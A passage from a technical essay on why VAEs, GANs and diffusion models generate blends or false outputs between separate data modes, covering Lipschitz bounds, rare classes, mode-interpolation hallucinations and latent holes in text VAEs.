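where g(k) is the reconstruction error as a fraction of ‖a‖², and R measures how strongly reconstruction counts against regularisation. A larger β gives a smaller R. The second term is the KL divergence.

For well-separated clusters, g(k) shrinks roughly as exp(−k/2). A modest increase in k therefore removes most of the remaining overlap, and there is little reason to separate the clusters further. The best k grows only as about 2 ln R. The worked example is the best solution for R ≈ 14, and Kalinin's formulas give these values for weaker regularisation:

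| R | width of the band | share of the path | share of prior draws | share of encoded draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.26 | 14% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 9% | 7% | 0.07% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 5% | 4% | 0.0004% |

Lowering β narrows the transition region only slowly. The encoded draws used in training become rare there much faster than the prior draws used in generation, because the ratio of prior draws to encoded draws in the region is roughly R. A model with very weak regularisation would still generate 4 per cent of its new images from a region where it had almost no training.

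Raising β has the opposite effect until the classes merge. When the clusters are close together, the loss is approximately R − (R − ½)m² plus a term in m⁴. If R is below ½, moving the centres apart raises the loss, so both classes get the same cloud. R = ½ is therefore the merging threshold given earlier, in terms of R. Just above it, at R = 0.55, the best centres are at ±0.33. The clouds overlap so much that the output at the centre of the +a cluster is only 0.12a, close to the average of the two prototypes.

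β does not have to be chosen in advance. *Taming VAEs* (2018) introduces an algorithm called GECO, which sets a limit on the reconstruction error and adjusts the balance between the two terms during training. With one model trained on CIFAR10, it reduced the KL divergence between the aggregate posterior and the prior from 725.2 to 45.3.

### What happened with trained digits

Kalinin compared these predictions with VAEs trained on 8-by-8-pixel images of the digits 0 and 1. He trained networks with two latent coordinates at β = 2, 4, 8 and 16, using three random seeds for each value. To find the transition region, he fitted a Gaussian to the cloud centres of each digit and marked where neither fit reached 90 per cent.

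The two classes moved closer together as β increased, until they were almost in the same place, as the theory predicted. The theory also predicted that the transition region would widen, but the measured region became narrower.

A likely reason for the disagreement is that the measurement used only the centres of the encoder's clouds and left out their spread. Near collapse, the centres gather in a small area while each cloud stays broad, so a fit to the centres can show a narrow boundary even though the clouds overlap almost completely. Kalinin also points out that real digits vary within each class and that training was finite. In a separate run, the measured width neither rose nor fell steadily during training.

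The experiment therefore supports the prediction that stronger regularisation brings classes together, but not the formula for the width. Testing the formula would require measuring the width of the full aggregate posterior, including the encoder's noise.

### Why rare classes get so little of the prior

In the earlier calculation, with R = 1,000, a class with 5 per cent of the data received only 0.2 per cent of the prior. Two properties of the optimum explain this.

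The aggregate posterior has mean zero, so each cluster's distance from the origin is inversely proportional to its share of the data. A class with 5 per cent of the data sits 19 times as far from the origin as one with 95 per cent. The KL term is also lower for wide clusters, but each cluster's contribution is weighted by the frequency of its class. Doubling the spread of the common cluster lowers the part of the loss that depends on the spreads by 0.95 × ln 2 = 0.66, while doubling the spread of the rare cluster lowers it by only 0.03. The common class therefore gets a wide cluster and the rare class a narrow one.

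In Kalinin's approximations, the common cluster is centred at −0.16 with a spread of 0.72, and the rare one at 3.1 with a spread of 0.08. The rare class is more probable only between about 2.8 and 3.5. Beyond 3.5, the common cluster is denser again because it is much wider. This interval lies in the tail of the prior, a standard Gaussian, which puts about 0.2 per cent of its probability there. A set of 10,000 generated images would therefore contain only about 20 from the rare class, compared with 500 in a training set of the same size.

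The problem is milder with stronger regularisation. At R = 10, the same class gets about 0.9 per cent of the prior. In related calculations, the encoding still captured 97 per cent of the variation within a rare class, so a model can have a low reconstruction error even if it rarely generates that class.

A very rare class may not get its own cluster. For a class with 1 per cent of the data, a separate cluster gives a lower loss than merging once R exceeds about 1.9. However, the merged arrangement remains a local minimum until R reaches about 12.6, so training that starts with the classes merged can leave them merged. An extra latent coordinate can allow the class to separate. In one calculation with three classes, a class with 2 per cent of the data stayed merged in one latent dimension but separated in two.

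### When a rare class sits inside a transition region

A rare class that resembles a blend of two common ones can end up between them. In Kalinin's example, the common shapes are circles and squares, and the rare one is a rounded square. He measures all squared distances between images as fractions of the squared distance between the circle and the square.

The best match for the rounded square is an even blend of circle and square, which leaves an error of 0.19. Reproducing it as a plain circle or square gives an error of 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, so a latent position in the middle of the transition region more than halves the error. The same position doesn't reduce the error for an elongated rhombus, because its best blend is 97 per cent circle. The rhombus instead merges with the circles or forms an island in the tail.

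The rounded square's effect depends on its frequency in the data and on R, calculated here for the circle and the square. If it makes up no more than 0.01 per cent of the data and R is about 4 or less, it can lie inside the transition region and slightly change the images decoded there without ever being the most probable class. If it makes up 3 per cent and R is at least 4, it gets its own band, and the path from circle to square passes through rounded squares. With R = 10, this band receives 5.6 per cent of the prior, almost twice the share of rounded squares in the data, so a rare class can be generated too often as well as too rarely.

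The result also depends on how the loss compares images. When Kalinin blurred the shapes before comparing them, the remaining error of the rounded square fell from 0.19 to 0.017. With this blurring, at R = 4, rounded squares with a frequency of 0.1 or 0.3 per cent moved from an island in the tail into the transition region.

These calculations use single prototype images, so they don't show how often trained networks do the same. They are still a reason to be cautious about discarding every latent point without a dominant class, because that would also discard the rounded squares in the transition region.

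### Why the centre of a ring decodes to an average

The blurred image at the centre of a ring of rotated digits follows from the same formula. Suppose the ring has radius ρ and the encoder's clouds have spread s. At a latent point with distance d from the centre in direction φ, the weight of the training image encoded at angle θ is proportional to

exp( ρd · cos(θ − φ)/s² )

At the centre, d is zero and every angle has the same weight. The best output is therefore the average over all rotations.

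Moving a short way from the centre favours one angle. With s = 0.2, the ring has a radius of about 1.39. The nearest angle has four times the weight of the opposite one at a distance of 0.02 from the centre, and about 1,000 times the weight at 0.1. Even at 0.1, neighbouring angles still contribute and the image remains somewhat blurred.

As β falls, this blurred core shrinks much faster than the transition region between two classes. Kalinin calculates that the core's share of the prior is proportional to β² when the ring is well defined, so reducing β to a tenth cuts the share to about a hundredth. In the two-class table, roughly the same reduction in β (raising R from 14 to 100) lowered the transition region's share only from 10 to 7 per cent. A model with a separate circular coordinate for the angle has no such core, because every value of that coordinate is a valid orientation.

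When Kalinin trained one VAE on rotated 0s, 1s, 3s and 8s, the digits formed nested rings in the latent space, with the 0s innermost and the 1s outermost. Moving around a ring changed the angle, and moving outwards changed the digit. Decoding points along a straight line through this space can therefore produce blends of different digits as well as different angles.

### Unreal blends, abrupt switches and real intermediates

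People may disagree about what should come between a 0 and a 1. *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer* (Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues, 2018) avoids this difficulty by using images of a line that starts at the centre and points in some direction. A correct interpolation rotates the line from one direction to the other by the shorter route. A decoder can fail by blending the two images, so that two faint lines appear at once, or by repeating the first line and then switching abruptly to the second.

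They used one score for how far the intermediate images were from real ones and another for how evenly the angle changed. A switch does well on the first score but badly on the second, while a blend does badly on both. They then trained several autoencoders with the same basic architecture and 64 latent coordinates:

| training method | what appeared between two lines |
|---|---|
| plain autoencoder | some reasonable paths, but mostly unrealistic images |
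| dropout, which randomly removes latent coordinates during training | an abrupt switch |
| denoising, which adds noise to the input images | often a blend of the two lines |
| VAE | mostly realistic lines, but by an uneven or roundabout route |
| autoencoder with a critic that looks for interpolated images | realistic lines with a smoothly changing angle |

The training data contained lines at every angle, so all these models had real intermediates to learn from. An unrealistic blend in an interpolation therefore doesn't show that the data lack intermediates. The VAE's result also shows that each image on a path can look real even when the path as a whole poorly describes how one item turns into the other.

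There can be real intermediates between two clusters, as in the Ising model, a grid of small magnets called spins. Each spin points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. *Variational Autoencoder Analysis of Ising Model Statistical Distributions and Phase Transitions* (2021) found partially magnetised grids between the latent regions for the two opposite orientations. This intermediate region widened near the temperature at which the overall magnetisation disappears.

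A point can lie in the right place between the clusters and still decode to an unrealistic grid. The average of an all-up grid and an all-down grid has zero magnetisation, but so does a real grid with one large patch of each. Their energies differ. If each spin is drawn at random with equal probability, only about half of neighbouring pairs agree. Nearly all pairs agree in the grid with two patches, so its energy is much lower. The Ising study compared the energy and magnetisation of generated grids with those of the training data, and found a far better match with three or more latent coordinates than with the usual two.

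### How the training loss changes the outcome

Suppose that, halfway between the prototypes +a and −a, the target is equally likely to be either one. If the decoder outputs their average, its squared error is always ‖a‖². If it outputs one of the prototypes, its error is zero half the time and 4‖a‖² the other half, or 2‖a‖² on average. Squared error therefore penalises choosing a prototype twice as much, on average, as blending the two.

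If training used the absolute error instead, the best value for each pixel would be the median. The best output would then be whichever prototype was more probable, even if only slightly, so the ideal decoder would switch abruptly from one to the other at the midpoint.

A GAN's generator is trained to produce images that a discriminator accepts as real, not to match particular training images. If no real image looks like a blend, the discriminator can learn to reject blends, and training then pushes the generator away from them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is why GANs did better than VAEs on complex photographs. A continuous generator still has to produce intermediate outputs somewhere between two separate kinds of image, but the region of latent space that produces them can be narrow.

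The critic of Berthelot and colleagues works similarly. It learns to estimate how far an image lies between two encoded images, and the autoencoder learns to bring that estimate to zero. This rewards realistic images but doesn't directly require a smooth path, so the smoothness was an experimental finding.

Diffusion models usually train with squared error too, but they can produce sharp images because they generate them in many steps. Kalinin illustrates this with a flow model, a close relative that gradually moves a point from random noise to an output. At each moment, the model estimates the average of the outputs that are still possible. If the possible outputs are −1 and +1, the band of positions where neither output reaches 90 per cent probability is 1.10 wide halfway through the process and 0.02 wide nine-tenths of the way through. By then, nearly every point has moved clearly towards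 one of the outputs, although a program that takes a finite number of steps can still leave some points in between.

For text, the result depends on whether the decoder chooses words independently. Suppose a latent point halfway between two clusters could stand for "the cat sat" or "a dog ran", with equal probability. If the decoder chooses each of the three words separately, it can produce eight sentences, and six of them, such as "the dog sat", mix the two originals. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that the best decoder of this type gives each word or pixel the right probability on its own, but the combined output is noisy because the decoder ignores how the parts depend on each other.

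A word-by-word decoder also receives the words it has already produced. Once it has chosen "the", the most probable next two words are "cat sat". If it has learned these probabilities well, it can therefore produce either original sentence but not a mixture. If it always takes the most probable word, its output switches abruptly between the two sentences at the point between the clusters where the most probable first word changes.

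Such a decoder can also do well without using the latent point. Zhao and colleagues tested this with PixelCNN, which generates images pixel by pixel in the same way. On MNIST, the usual VAE loss produced sharp images but led to complete posterior collapse. When they removed the KL term, the decoder used the latent point, but points drawn from the prior no longer gave sensible images. The model still produced good digits if they repeatedly encoded an image, drew a latent point from its cloud and decoded that point. This procedure kept the latent points in regions that the encoder had used during training.

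## Must a continuous generator produce false outputs between separate kinds of data?

If two kinds of data are completely separate, a continuous generator that produces both must also produce outputs that belong to neither. These false outputs can be very rare, but only if the generator's output changes steeply between the two kinds, and such generators are hard to train.

### Why the outputs have to connect

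Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018) give a simple example in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*. The data contain only the numbers −2 and +2, and the latent points are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A continuous generator that outputs −2 at one latent point and +2 at another must also output every number in between, none of which occurs in the data.

The same holds for images. A set is connected if no gap splits it into two parts. The latent space of a Gaussian prior is connected, and a continuous map turns a connected set into another connected set. A generator that can draw both a bird and a cat can therefore draw a continuous series of images between them. If real photographs contain no such series, some of these images show neither a bird nor a cat. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022)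 proves this for any continuous generator with a connected latent distribution, including VAEs, GANs and normalising flows (generators built from invertible layers).

The proof doesn't depend on the training loss, so both the averaging decoder from the previous section and a GAN's generator must produce some outputs in the gap between the kinds of data. The averaging decoder produces blends there, and the GAN's generator may produce something else.

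The proof also doesn't establish how often false outputs occur. If the generator in the small example rises in a straight line from −2 to +2 as z goes from −0.5 to 0.5, and is flat elsewhere, half of its outputs are false. If it makes the same rise between −0.0005 and 0.0005, one output in 2,000 is false, but the slope is 4,000 instead of 4.

### How steep the generator has to be

For a Gaussian latent space, the trade-off between steepness and false outputs can be stated exactly. Let D be the distance between the two groups, and count an output as correct if it lies within a tolerance t of either group. This leaves a gap of D − 2t between the two sets of correct outputs. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L, moving a latent point by a distance d moves the output by at most Ld, so two latent points whose outputs lie on opposite sides of the gap are at least (D − 2t)/L apart. A band at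 least this wide separates the two groups' latent points, and every point in the band gives a false output.

The band contains the least probability when it is flat, which follows from a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Only the position across the band then matters. Let p be the share of outputs in the first group and η the share in between. The quantile Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard Gaussian number falls with probability p. A flat band with these shares runs from Φ⁻¹(p) to Φ⁻¹(p + η), so

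L ≥ (D − 2t) / (Φ⁻¹(p + η) − Φ⁻¹(p))

This rearranges a theorem from *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022). For two equally common groups with 1 per cent of outputs in between, p is 0.495 and p + η is 0.505. Their quantiles are −0.0125 and 0.0125, so L must be about 40 times the remaining gap.

| share of outputs in between | smallest L, in multiples of the remaining gap |
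|---|---|
| 10% | 4 |
| 1% | 40 |
| 0.1% | 400 |

Adding latent coordinates doesn't change these numbers, but making the groups unequal does, because the band can then lie further out in the Gaussian, where a strip of the same width contains less probability. If one group accounts for 5 per cent of the outputs and 1 per cent lie in between, L has to be only 11 times the gap.

The two-prototype decoder that Kalinin analysed comes fairly close to the limit. Its transition region holds 10.3 per cent of the prior, and across that region the output covers 80 per cent of the distance between the prototypes. For these values, the formula requires L to be at least 3.1 times the full distance between the prototypes, and the decoder's steepest slope is 4.2 times that distance.

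If the groups are fully separate, no finite steepness L can reduce the share of outputs between them to zero. If they overlap slightly, an exact match is possible, but Salmona and colleagues show that the required L grows extremely fast with distance. For two equally common Gaussian groups with standard deviation 1 and centres at −m and +m, L must be at least exp(m²/2), which is 7.4 for m = 2, 90 for m = 3 and about 5 × 10²¹ for m = 10. It grows this fast because an exact match has to reproduce even the almost empty middle. If we accept 1 per cent of outputs in between and count anything within 3 of a centre as correct, the requirement for m = 10 falls to about 40 times the remaining gap of 14, or 560.

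### Why steep generators are hard to train

In a VAE, the encoder's noise makes a steep decoder's reconstructions worse, so training favours less steep decoders. In a GAN, a small change to the weights can move the point where the generator jumps between groups, so latent points near the jump suddenly give a different kind of image. Developers often limit the generator's steepness to keep training stable. BigGAN uses spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input, and StyleGAN2 penalises irregularities in the Jacobian.

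Salmona and colleagues tested the effect on 50,000 numbers drawn from two Gaussian groups. When the groups were centred at −10 and +10, the VAE generated both groups but also many values in between. The GAN reached much larger Lipschitz constants and generated fewer values in between, but it missed parts of the groups. Both models produced about as few false outputs as the theorem allowed for their Lipschitz constants, so the limit matters in practice, at least for such simple data.

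When spectral normalisation kept the GAN's Lipschitz constant L below 1, the GAN concentrated on one group. Salmona and colleagues then replaced the normalisation with a penalty that pushed L towards 5, 15 or 25. As L rose, the GAN began to generate both groups but became more prone to mode collapse, in which it produces only a small part of the variety in the data. Adding layers to the VAE decoder allowed it to become steeper, but adding layers to the GAN made its training much less stable.

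### What happens with more groups

A GAN can also avoid false outputs by leaving out a whole group. Khayatkhoei and colleagues argue that this is one reason GANs fail to cover their training data. When they trained a single generator on four separate line segments, it covered all four but joined them up, with the same connecting shape in five training runs. The shape avoided the large empty centre, so the false region was small, but the generator could not remove it.

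They also mixed 20,000 celebrity faces with 20,000 bedrooms. A single generator produced some images that combined a face with a bedroom.

With many groups, the latent space needs many borders. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020) studied the effect on precision, the share of generated outputs that lie within the range of the real data, in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*. They proved that the precision of a generator with fixed steepness falls towards zero as it divides the latent space equally among more and more groups. In a two-dimensional experiment with 25 groups placed far apart, precision was already close to zero.

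The arrangement of the borders matters too. Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, use a theorem by Milman and Neeman about dividing a Gaussian into equally likely regions with the least probability near the borders. If there are at most one more regions than latent coordinates, the best borders are flat and meet at the origin. For three groups, they form three equal wedges. Issenhuth and colleagues show that a steep enough generator with this arrangement has nearly the best possible precision, provided that the groups are equally common and roughly the same distance apart. They also prove that, for m groups and a smallest distance D between their centres, precision is at most

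1 − (D/L) · √(ln m) · e^(−3/2)

With ten groups and L = 10D, the limit is about 97 per cent.

Trained GANs seem to move towards this arrangement. For MNIST, a linear classifier could predict the digit from the latent point 90 per cent of the time, which suggests that the borders between digits are nearly flat. On CIFAR-10, Issenhuth and colleagues trained generators of five widths and found a correlation of 0.98 between precision and the linear classifier's accuracy. This doesn't show that flatter borders caused the higher precision, because widening the generator could improve both.

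They also tested whether the GANs performed poorly because the latent space had the wrong number of dimensions. They generated an artificial version of CIFAR-10 from class labels and only five latent coordinates, so each class could vary in at most five ways. New GANs trained on it without labels levelled off at the same precision as on the real photographs. The gaps between classes therefore seem to limit precision more than the dimension does.

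### Are real images separate?

GANs generate convincing faces, possibly because face photographs do not form well-separated groups, as Salmona and colleagues suggest. Age, pose and lighting all vary gradually, so a generator can often move from one face to another through other plausible faces. If the groups are not well separated, the good results don't contradict the theorem, but the theorem also implies little about faces.

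Khayatkhoei and colleagues assumed that their data were disconnected and left testing this to future work. Brown and colleagues tried to test this assumption by training a separate Wasserstein autoencoder for each class and comparing the results with those of one model for the whole dataset, using the same amount of compute. As a control, they also split the data at random. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better.

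| dataset | one model | split by class | split at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

For MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, splitting by class improved the results and splitting at random made them worse, as we would expect if the classes were separate. The result for house numbers is unclear, since the random split did best. Brown and colleagues attribute the failure of the class split on CIFAR-100 to the small number of images per class, although a random split into the same number of parts gives each model just as few images. Splitting CIFAR-100 into clusters of images instead of labelled classes did lower the distance, to 134.3.

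Better results from separate models don't prove that the gaps are empty. The classes could differ so much that a specialised model is easier to train, even if a few real images lie between them. Issenhuth and colleagues offer weaker evidence. They grouped images with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of several centres, and found that a linear classifier could recover the groups with 93 to 98 per cent accuracy. But k-means always separates groups with flat borders, so a linear classifier would do well even on a cloud of points without any gaps.

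The Lipschitz bound applies even when the gaps contain some real images, as long as these are much rarer there than the generator's steepness allows its own outputs to be.

### Using several generators or rejecting steep outputs

A model with several generators can represent separate groups without filling the gaps between them, because each generator can cover its own group. Khayatkhoei and colleagues trained such a model together with a network that predicts which generator made each image. Training the generators to make this prediction easy pushes them towards different groups.

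Choosing the number of generators is difficult. If there are too few, some have to cover several groups. If there are too many and the model uses them equally often, some share a group and cover only parts of it, or produce images unlike anything in the data. Khayatkhoei and colleagues therefore let the model learn how often to use each generator, so it can stop using the unnecessary ones. On the mixture of faces and bedrooms, the Fréchet Inception Distance fell from 8.30 with a single generator to 7.96 with several used equally often, and to 7.67 with learned frequencies.

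Such a model also has no continuous path in latent space from one generator's output to another's, so a traversal between them has to include a jump.

Tanielian and colleagues keep a single generator and reject the outputs with the largest Jacobians. If false outputs come from a narrow band where the generator is steep, a large Jacobian suggests that an output is false. Computing the whole Jacobian for an image is slow, so they decode about ten slightly shifted copies of the latent point and measure how much the output changes. On a mixture of nine Gaussian groups, the 70 per cent of outputs with the smallest Jacobians were almost all correct.

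The next table compares one GAN, the same GAN after rejecting the steepest 20 per cent of its outputs, and the model with several generators. Precision and recall are percentages.

| dataset and method | precision | recall | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one generator | 91.2 | 93.7 | 24.3 |
| MNIST, with rejection | 93.3 | 91.8 | 33.1 |
| MNIST, several generators | 93.4 | 92.3 | 16.8 |
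| Fashion-MNIST, one generator | 86.3 | 88.2 | 259.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, with rejection | 89.8 | 84.9 | 396.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, several generators | 87.4 | 88.1 | 253.0 |

Rejection raised precision on both datasets but lowered recall and made the Fréchet distance much worse. Tanielian and colleagues discount the distance because it treats each set of samples as a single Gaussian. They also conclude that several generators are unnecessary, but their MNIST results don't support this. The model with several generators had about the same precision and did better on recall and Fréchet distance.

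A large Jacobian shows only that the output changes quickly, so rejecting points where it is large might also remove rare but real shapes like Kalinin's rounded squares. Issenhuth and colleagues reject latent points near the borders during training as well. Their precision on CIFAR-10 rose from 72.8 to 74.9 per cent, but recall fell from 62.6 to 59.2.

### Do diffusion and flow models escape?

A diffusion model can stretch distances greatly even if each of its steps stretches them only slightly. If each step increases the distance between two nearby points by up to 5 per cent, 100 steps can increase it by a factor of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. In a flow model, which moves points continuously, the corresponding factor is the exponential of the Lipschitz constant added up over time. *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees* (2025) describes such a factor as one of the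 key difficulties in analysing these models, because it also lets small errors grow.

Training a diffusion model doesn't have to adjust this steep overall map directly. The network learns to remove noise one step at a time, so its output can change gradually with its input and remain stable. In the experiment by Salmona and colleagues with two groups of numbers, the diffusion model's network had a much smaller Lipschitz constant than the GAN's generator, yet the model produced fewer values between the groups.

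They got similar results with images, using 10,000 noisy copies each of one picture of a 3 and one picture of a 7. The VAE and the GAN both failed to reproduce the noisy copies. The diffusion model reproduced both groups without producing images in between, though in the wrong proportions. All three models did better on the full set of real 3s and 7s, perhaps because real digits are less clearly separated than copies of two pictures.

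The argument about connected sets still applies to a generator that works in many steps, because a chain of continuous steps is itself continuous. If the generator adds new noise at each step, we can treat all the random numbers together as one long latent point, and the same argument holds. Using many steps makes false outputs rarer but can't rule them out.

Using fewer steps loses some of this advantage. *One-Shot Generative Flows* (2026) proves impossibility results for flows meant to work in a single step when the data fall into separate groups. In one dimension, a similar result holds even if a small share ε of the data lies outside the two groups.

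### Samples between modes in diffusion models

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) looked for false outputs in trained diffusion models. A mode is a peak in the data distribution, and mode interpolation means generating samples between two modes, where there is practically no real data. They trained a model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow Gaussian groups centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a spread of 0.05. Some of the 100 million numbers it generated fell in the gaps between groups, where the training set had none. These false outputs became rarer with more training data, more denoising steps or a wider gap.

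With 25 groups arranged in a square grid, the false samples appeared only between nearest neighbours. This suggests that the model doesn't connect every pair of groups equally, although a connected set of outputs doesn't require equal connections.

Aithal and colleagues trace the false samples to the score, the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. The score points towards more probable data and determines how the model removes noise. Halfway between two groups, the true score switches abruptly from pointing at one to the other. The trained network learned a smoother change that pushed samples only weakly near the middle, so some stayed there. When they replaced the network's estimate with the true score, they found no false samples. This is good evidence that the errors came from the learned score, at least in the toy model.

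Their image experiments are harder to interpret. In one dataset, each picture had one column for a triangle, one for a square and one for a pentagon, and each shape appeared in its column with probability ½. About 5 per cent of the generated pictures contained two copies of the same shape, which never happened in training. These pictures weren't pixel blends of training pictures, and Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation took place in the network's internal activations instead. They support this with a two-dimensional map of the activations, which is weaker evidence than the test with the true score because such maps distort distances. Another possible explanation is that the network processes different parts of a picture too independently to prevent a shape from appearing twice.

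They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands, and some of the hands it generated had missing or extra fingers. These errors resemble the duplicated shapes and may have the same cause, but no one knows the true score for hands, so they couldn't repeat the decisive test.

### Detecting these samples

At each step, a diffusion model also predicts the finished output. This prediction soon settles for a sample within a group, but for one near the border, small movements can keep shifting the prediction from one group to the other. Aithal and colleagues therefore measure the variance of the prediction over a chosen range of steps. Four successive predictions of 1.2, 1.8, 1.3 and 1.7 have a variance of 0.065, while predictions of 2.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 2.01 have a variance of only 0.000025. Like a large Jacobian, a high variance indicates that a small movement has a large effect.

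| data | false samples removed | correct samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| three groups on a line | 95% | 98% |
| 25 groups on a grid | 96% | 95% |
| simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| hands | 80% | 81% |

The result for hands comes from 88 images with five fingers and 40 with the wrong number, all labelled manually. Filtering would reduce the share of false images in this set from 31 to about 10 per cent, but it would also discard 17 good images. Aithal and colleagues chose different ranges of steps for different datasets, so someone using the score on new data would first need some labelled examples.

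Filtering matters more when a model trains on the output of an earlier one. On the 25 groups, repeated such training increased the number of false samples, and after 20 rounds the groups had almost merged into one. Removing high-variance samples before each round slowed the deterioration.

### Is a sample between modes always an error?

Later work largely accepts the smooth score as the cause. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a lower bound on the model's density at a given distance from the data. The score is the slope of the log density, so if it can change only slowly, the density can't fall quickly at the edge of a group. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes sharpening the score between modes. *When to Lock Attention* (2026) applies the variance measure to video generation but doesn't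 independently test the cause.

The sampling method also affects how often false outputs occur. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) compares DDIM, which adds no randomness after the initial noise, with DDPM, which adds new noise at each step. A DDIM sample near the midpoint between two groups can get stuck there because the score pushes it only weakly towards either one. In DDPM, the added noise can move such a sample far enough to one side for the score to carry it into a group. In the paper's experiments, even a little added noise helped.

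Researchers disagree more about whether interpolation is a fault. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that researchers had seen mode interpolation in generative models before Aithal and colleagues named it, and that some of the results are desirable. A user might want a combination of attributes that the training set lacks.

A smooth score also helps a model produce new samples. If a network learned the exact score of its finite training set, it would generate copies of the training examples. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) shows mathematically how smoothing leads to new samples between training points that lie on a line. *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) finds the same effect on curved data. As smoothing increased, the generated points went from staying close to the training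 examples to filling in the rest of the curve.

The network receives only individual examples, which don't always show whether a gap separates two kinds of data or would have been filled by more examples. Sharpening the score everywhere could therefore remove good new samples along with false ones. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that networks with more capacity reproduce the abrupt changes in the training set's score more closely, so a larger model might produce fewer samples between separate groups but copy more of its training data.

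## What lies in low-density regions, and how can they be detected?

Outputs from low-density regions often keep the general form of the training data but lose the specifics. A text decoder may write a grammatical sentence on the wrong topic, and a molecule decoder may write a string of chemical symbols that describes no possible molecule. Several measures can help find these regions, but a latent point that looks suspicious by one measure can look ordinary by another.

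### Changing the sentiment of a restaurant review

In *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019) tried to switch reviews between negative and positive by changing one latent coordinate. They trained a β-VAE with 80 latent coordinates and β = 0.35 on Yelp restaurant reviews. One coordinate predicted a review's sentiment about 75 per cent of the time, while the others did no better than chance, at about 50 per cent.

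Moving this coordinate by one standard deviation usually didn't change the sentiment. Moving it to the highest or lowest value in the training data changed the sentiment, but often changed the review's subject too. For example, a complaint about a pizza without toppings became praise for the service and food in Charlotte.

Xu and colleagues explained this with their Latent Vacancy Hypothesis, which holds that the aggregate posterior of a text VAE has vacant, low-density regions where the decoder "may fail to generalize". They tested it by computing the aggregate posterior density at the latent points of 1,000 test reviews, before and after each move. Larger moves led to lower densities, but this would also happen in a single Gaussian cluster without gaps, where the density four standard deviations from the centre is about 3,000 times lower than at the centre.

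They also tested for gaps directly by drawing latent points from the encoder's distributions, grouping nearby points, and checking whether the groups formed one connected network. The groups were connected for a β-VAE trained on images, apart from some noise at the finest scale, but split into many separate pieces at every scale for one trained on text.

Xu and colleagues then built a model that confines part of the latent point to a small region and encourages the encoder to fill it. Moves within this region barely lowered the density, and they changed the sentiment while mostly keeping the topic. This supports the explanation, although the new model also differed from the old one in other ways.

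### Are the holes vacant?

Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, rejected the hypothesis after searching five VAEs on four datasets. They defined a hole as a region where the decoder's output changes unusually fast, rather than as a region of low density.

Their program reduced the 32 latent coordinates to eight principal components and drew a box around eight encoded training sentences. It then moved through the box parallel to the components, in steps of one hundredth of the encoder's smallest spread, and divided each change in output by the distance moved. It counted points where this ratio was unusually high as holes and started new paths from them. Each run stopped after about 200 holes, and 50 runs gave 10,000 holes for each combination of model and dataset.

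To judge the sentences from these holes, Li and colleagues computed their perplexity under GPT, a separate language model. For a sentence of n words w₁ to wₙ, perplexity is

exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words) )

If a language model gives three words the probabilities ½, ⅛ and ¼, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen evenly among four words each time. Lower values mean the sentence is more predictable. In practice, the units are often parts of words rather than whole words.

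The next table gives average perplexities for the plain VAE. The "nearby" points are one step from a hole, and the untrained decoder received the same latent points as the trained one.

| training data | holes | nearby points | untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 428 | 386 | 18,241 |
| Yahoo | 872 | 831 | 18,736 |
| SNLI (short descriptive sentences) | 1,569 | 1,529 | 41,247 |
| Wikipedia | 2,443 | 2,357 | 5,377 |

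In all 20 combinations, perplexity was 1 to 15 per cent higher in holes than nearby, and the difference was statistically significant in 18. The untrained decoder's perplexity was 2 to 61 times that of the holes. Its output was a list of unrelated words, while sentences from holes mostly followed basic grammar, even if they made little sense, such as one that described a bridge as an old gentleman.

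Holes are therefore worse than their surroundings but not empty, at least under this definition. The untrained decoder is a weak comparison, though, because a trained word-by-word decoder can write grammatical sentences even if it doesn't use the latent point. Fluent output from a hole shows only that the decoder has learned English, not that the latent point determines the topic.

The holes may not be in low-density regions. In one three-dimensional example, the search box was about 0.1 wide and the latent space more than 5, so the whole search took place close to encoded training sentences. A hole and its neighbour were also only a hundredth of an encoder spread apart, and at one spread from a cloud's centre, a step of that size changes the cloud's density by about 1 per cent. The comparison therefore shows what happens where the output changes abruptly, but not what happens where training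 put few points.

Xu and colleagues had reported that large moves lost the content of the review, which perplexity doesn't measure. Their results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because a decoder can write a fluent sentence that describes the wrong restaurant.

### Does an abrupt change imply a low density?

Li and colleagues also offer a proof that their method finds every hole a density test would find, but a collapsed coordinate is a counterexample. Moving a latent point far along that coordinate takes it into a region of very low density without changing the output.

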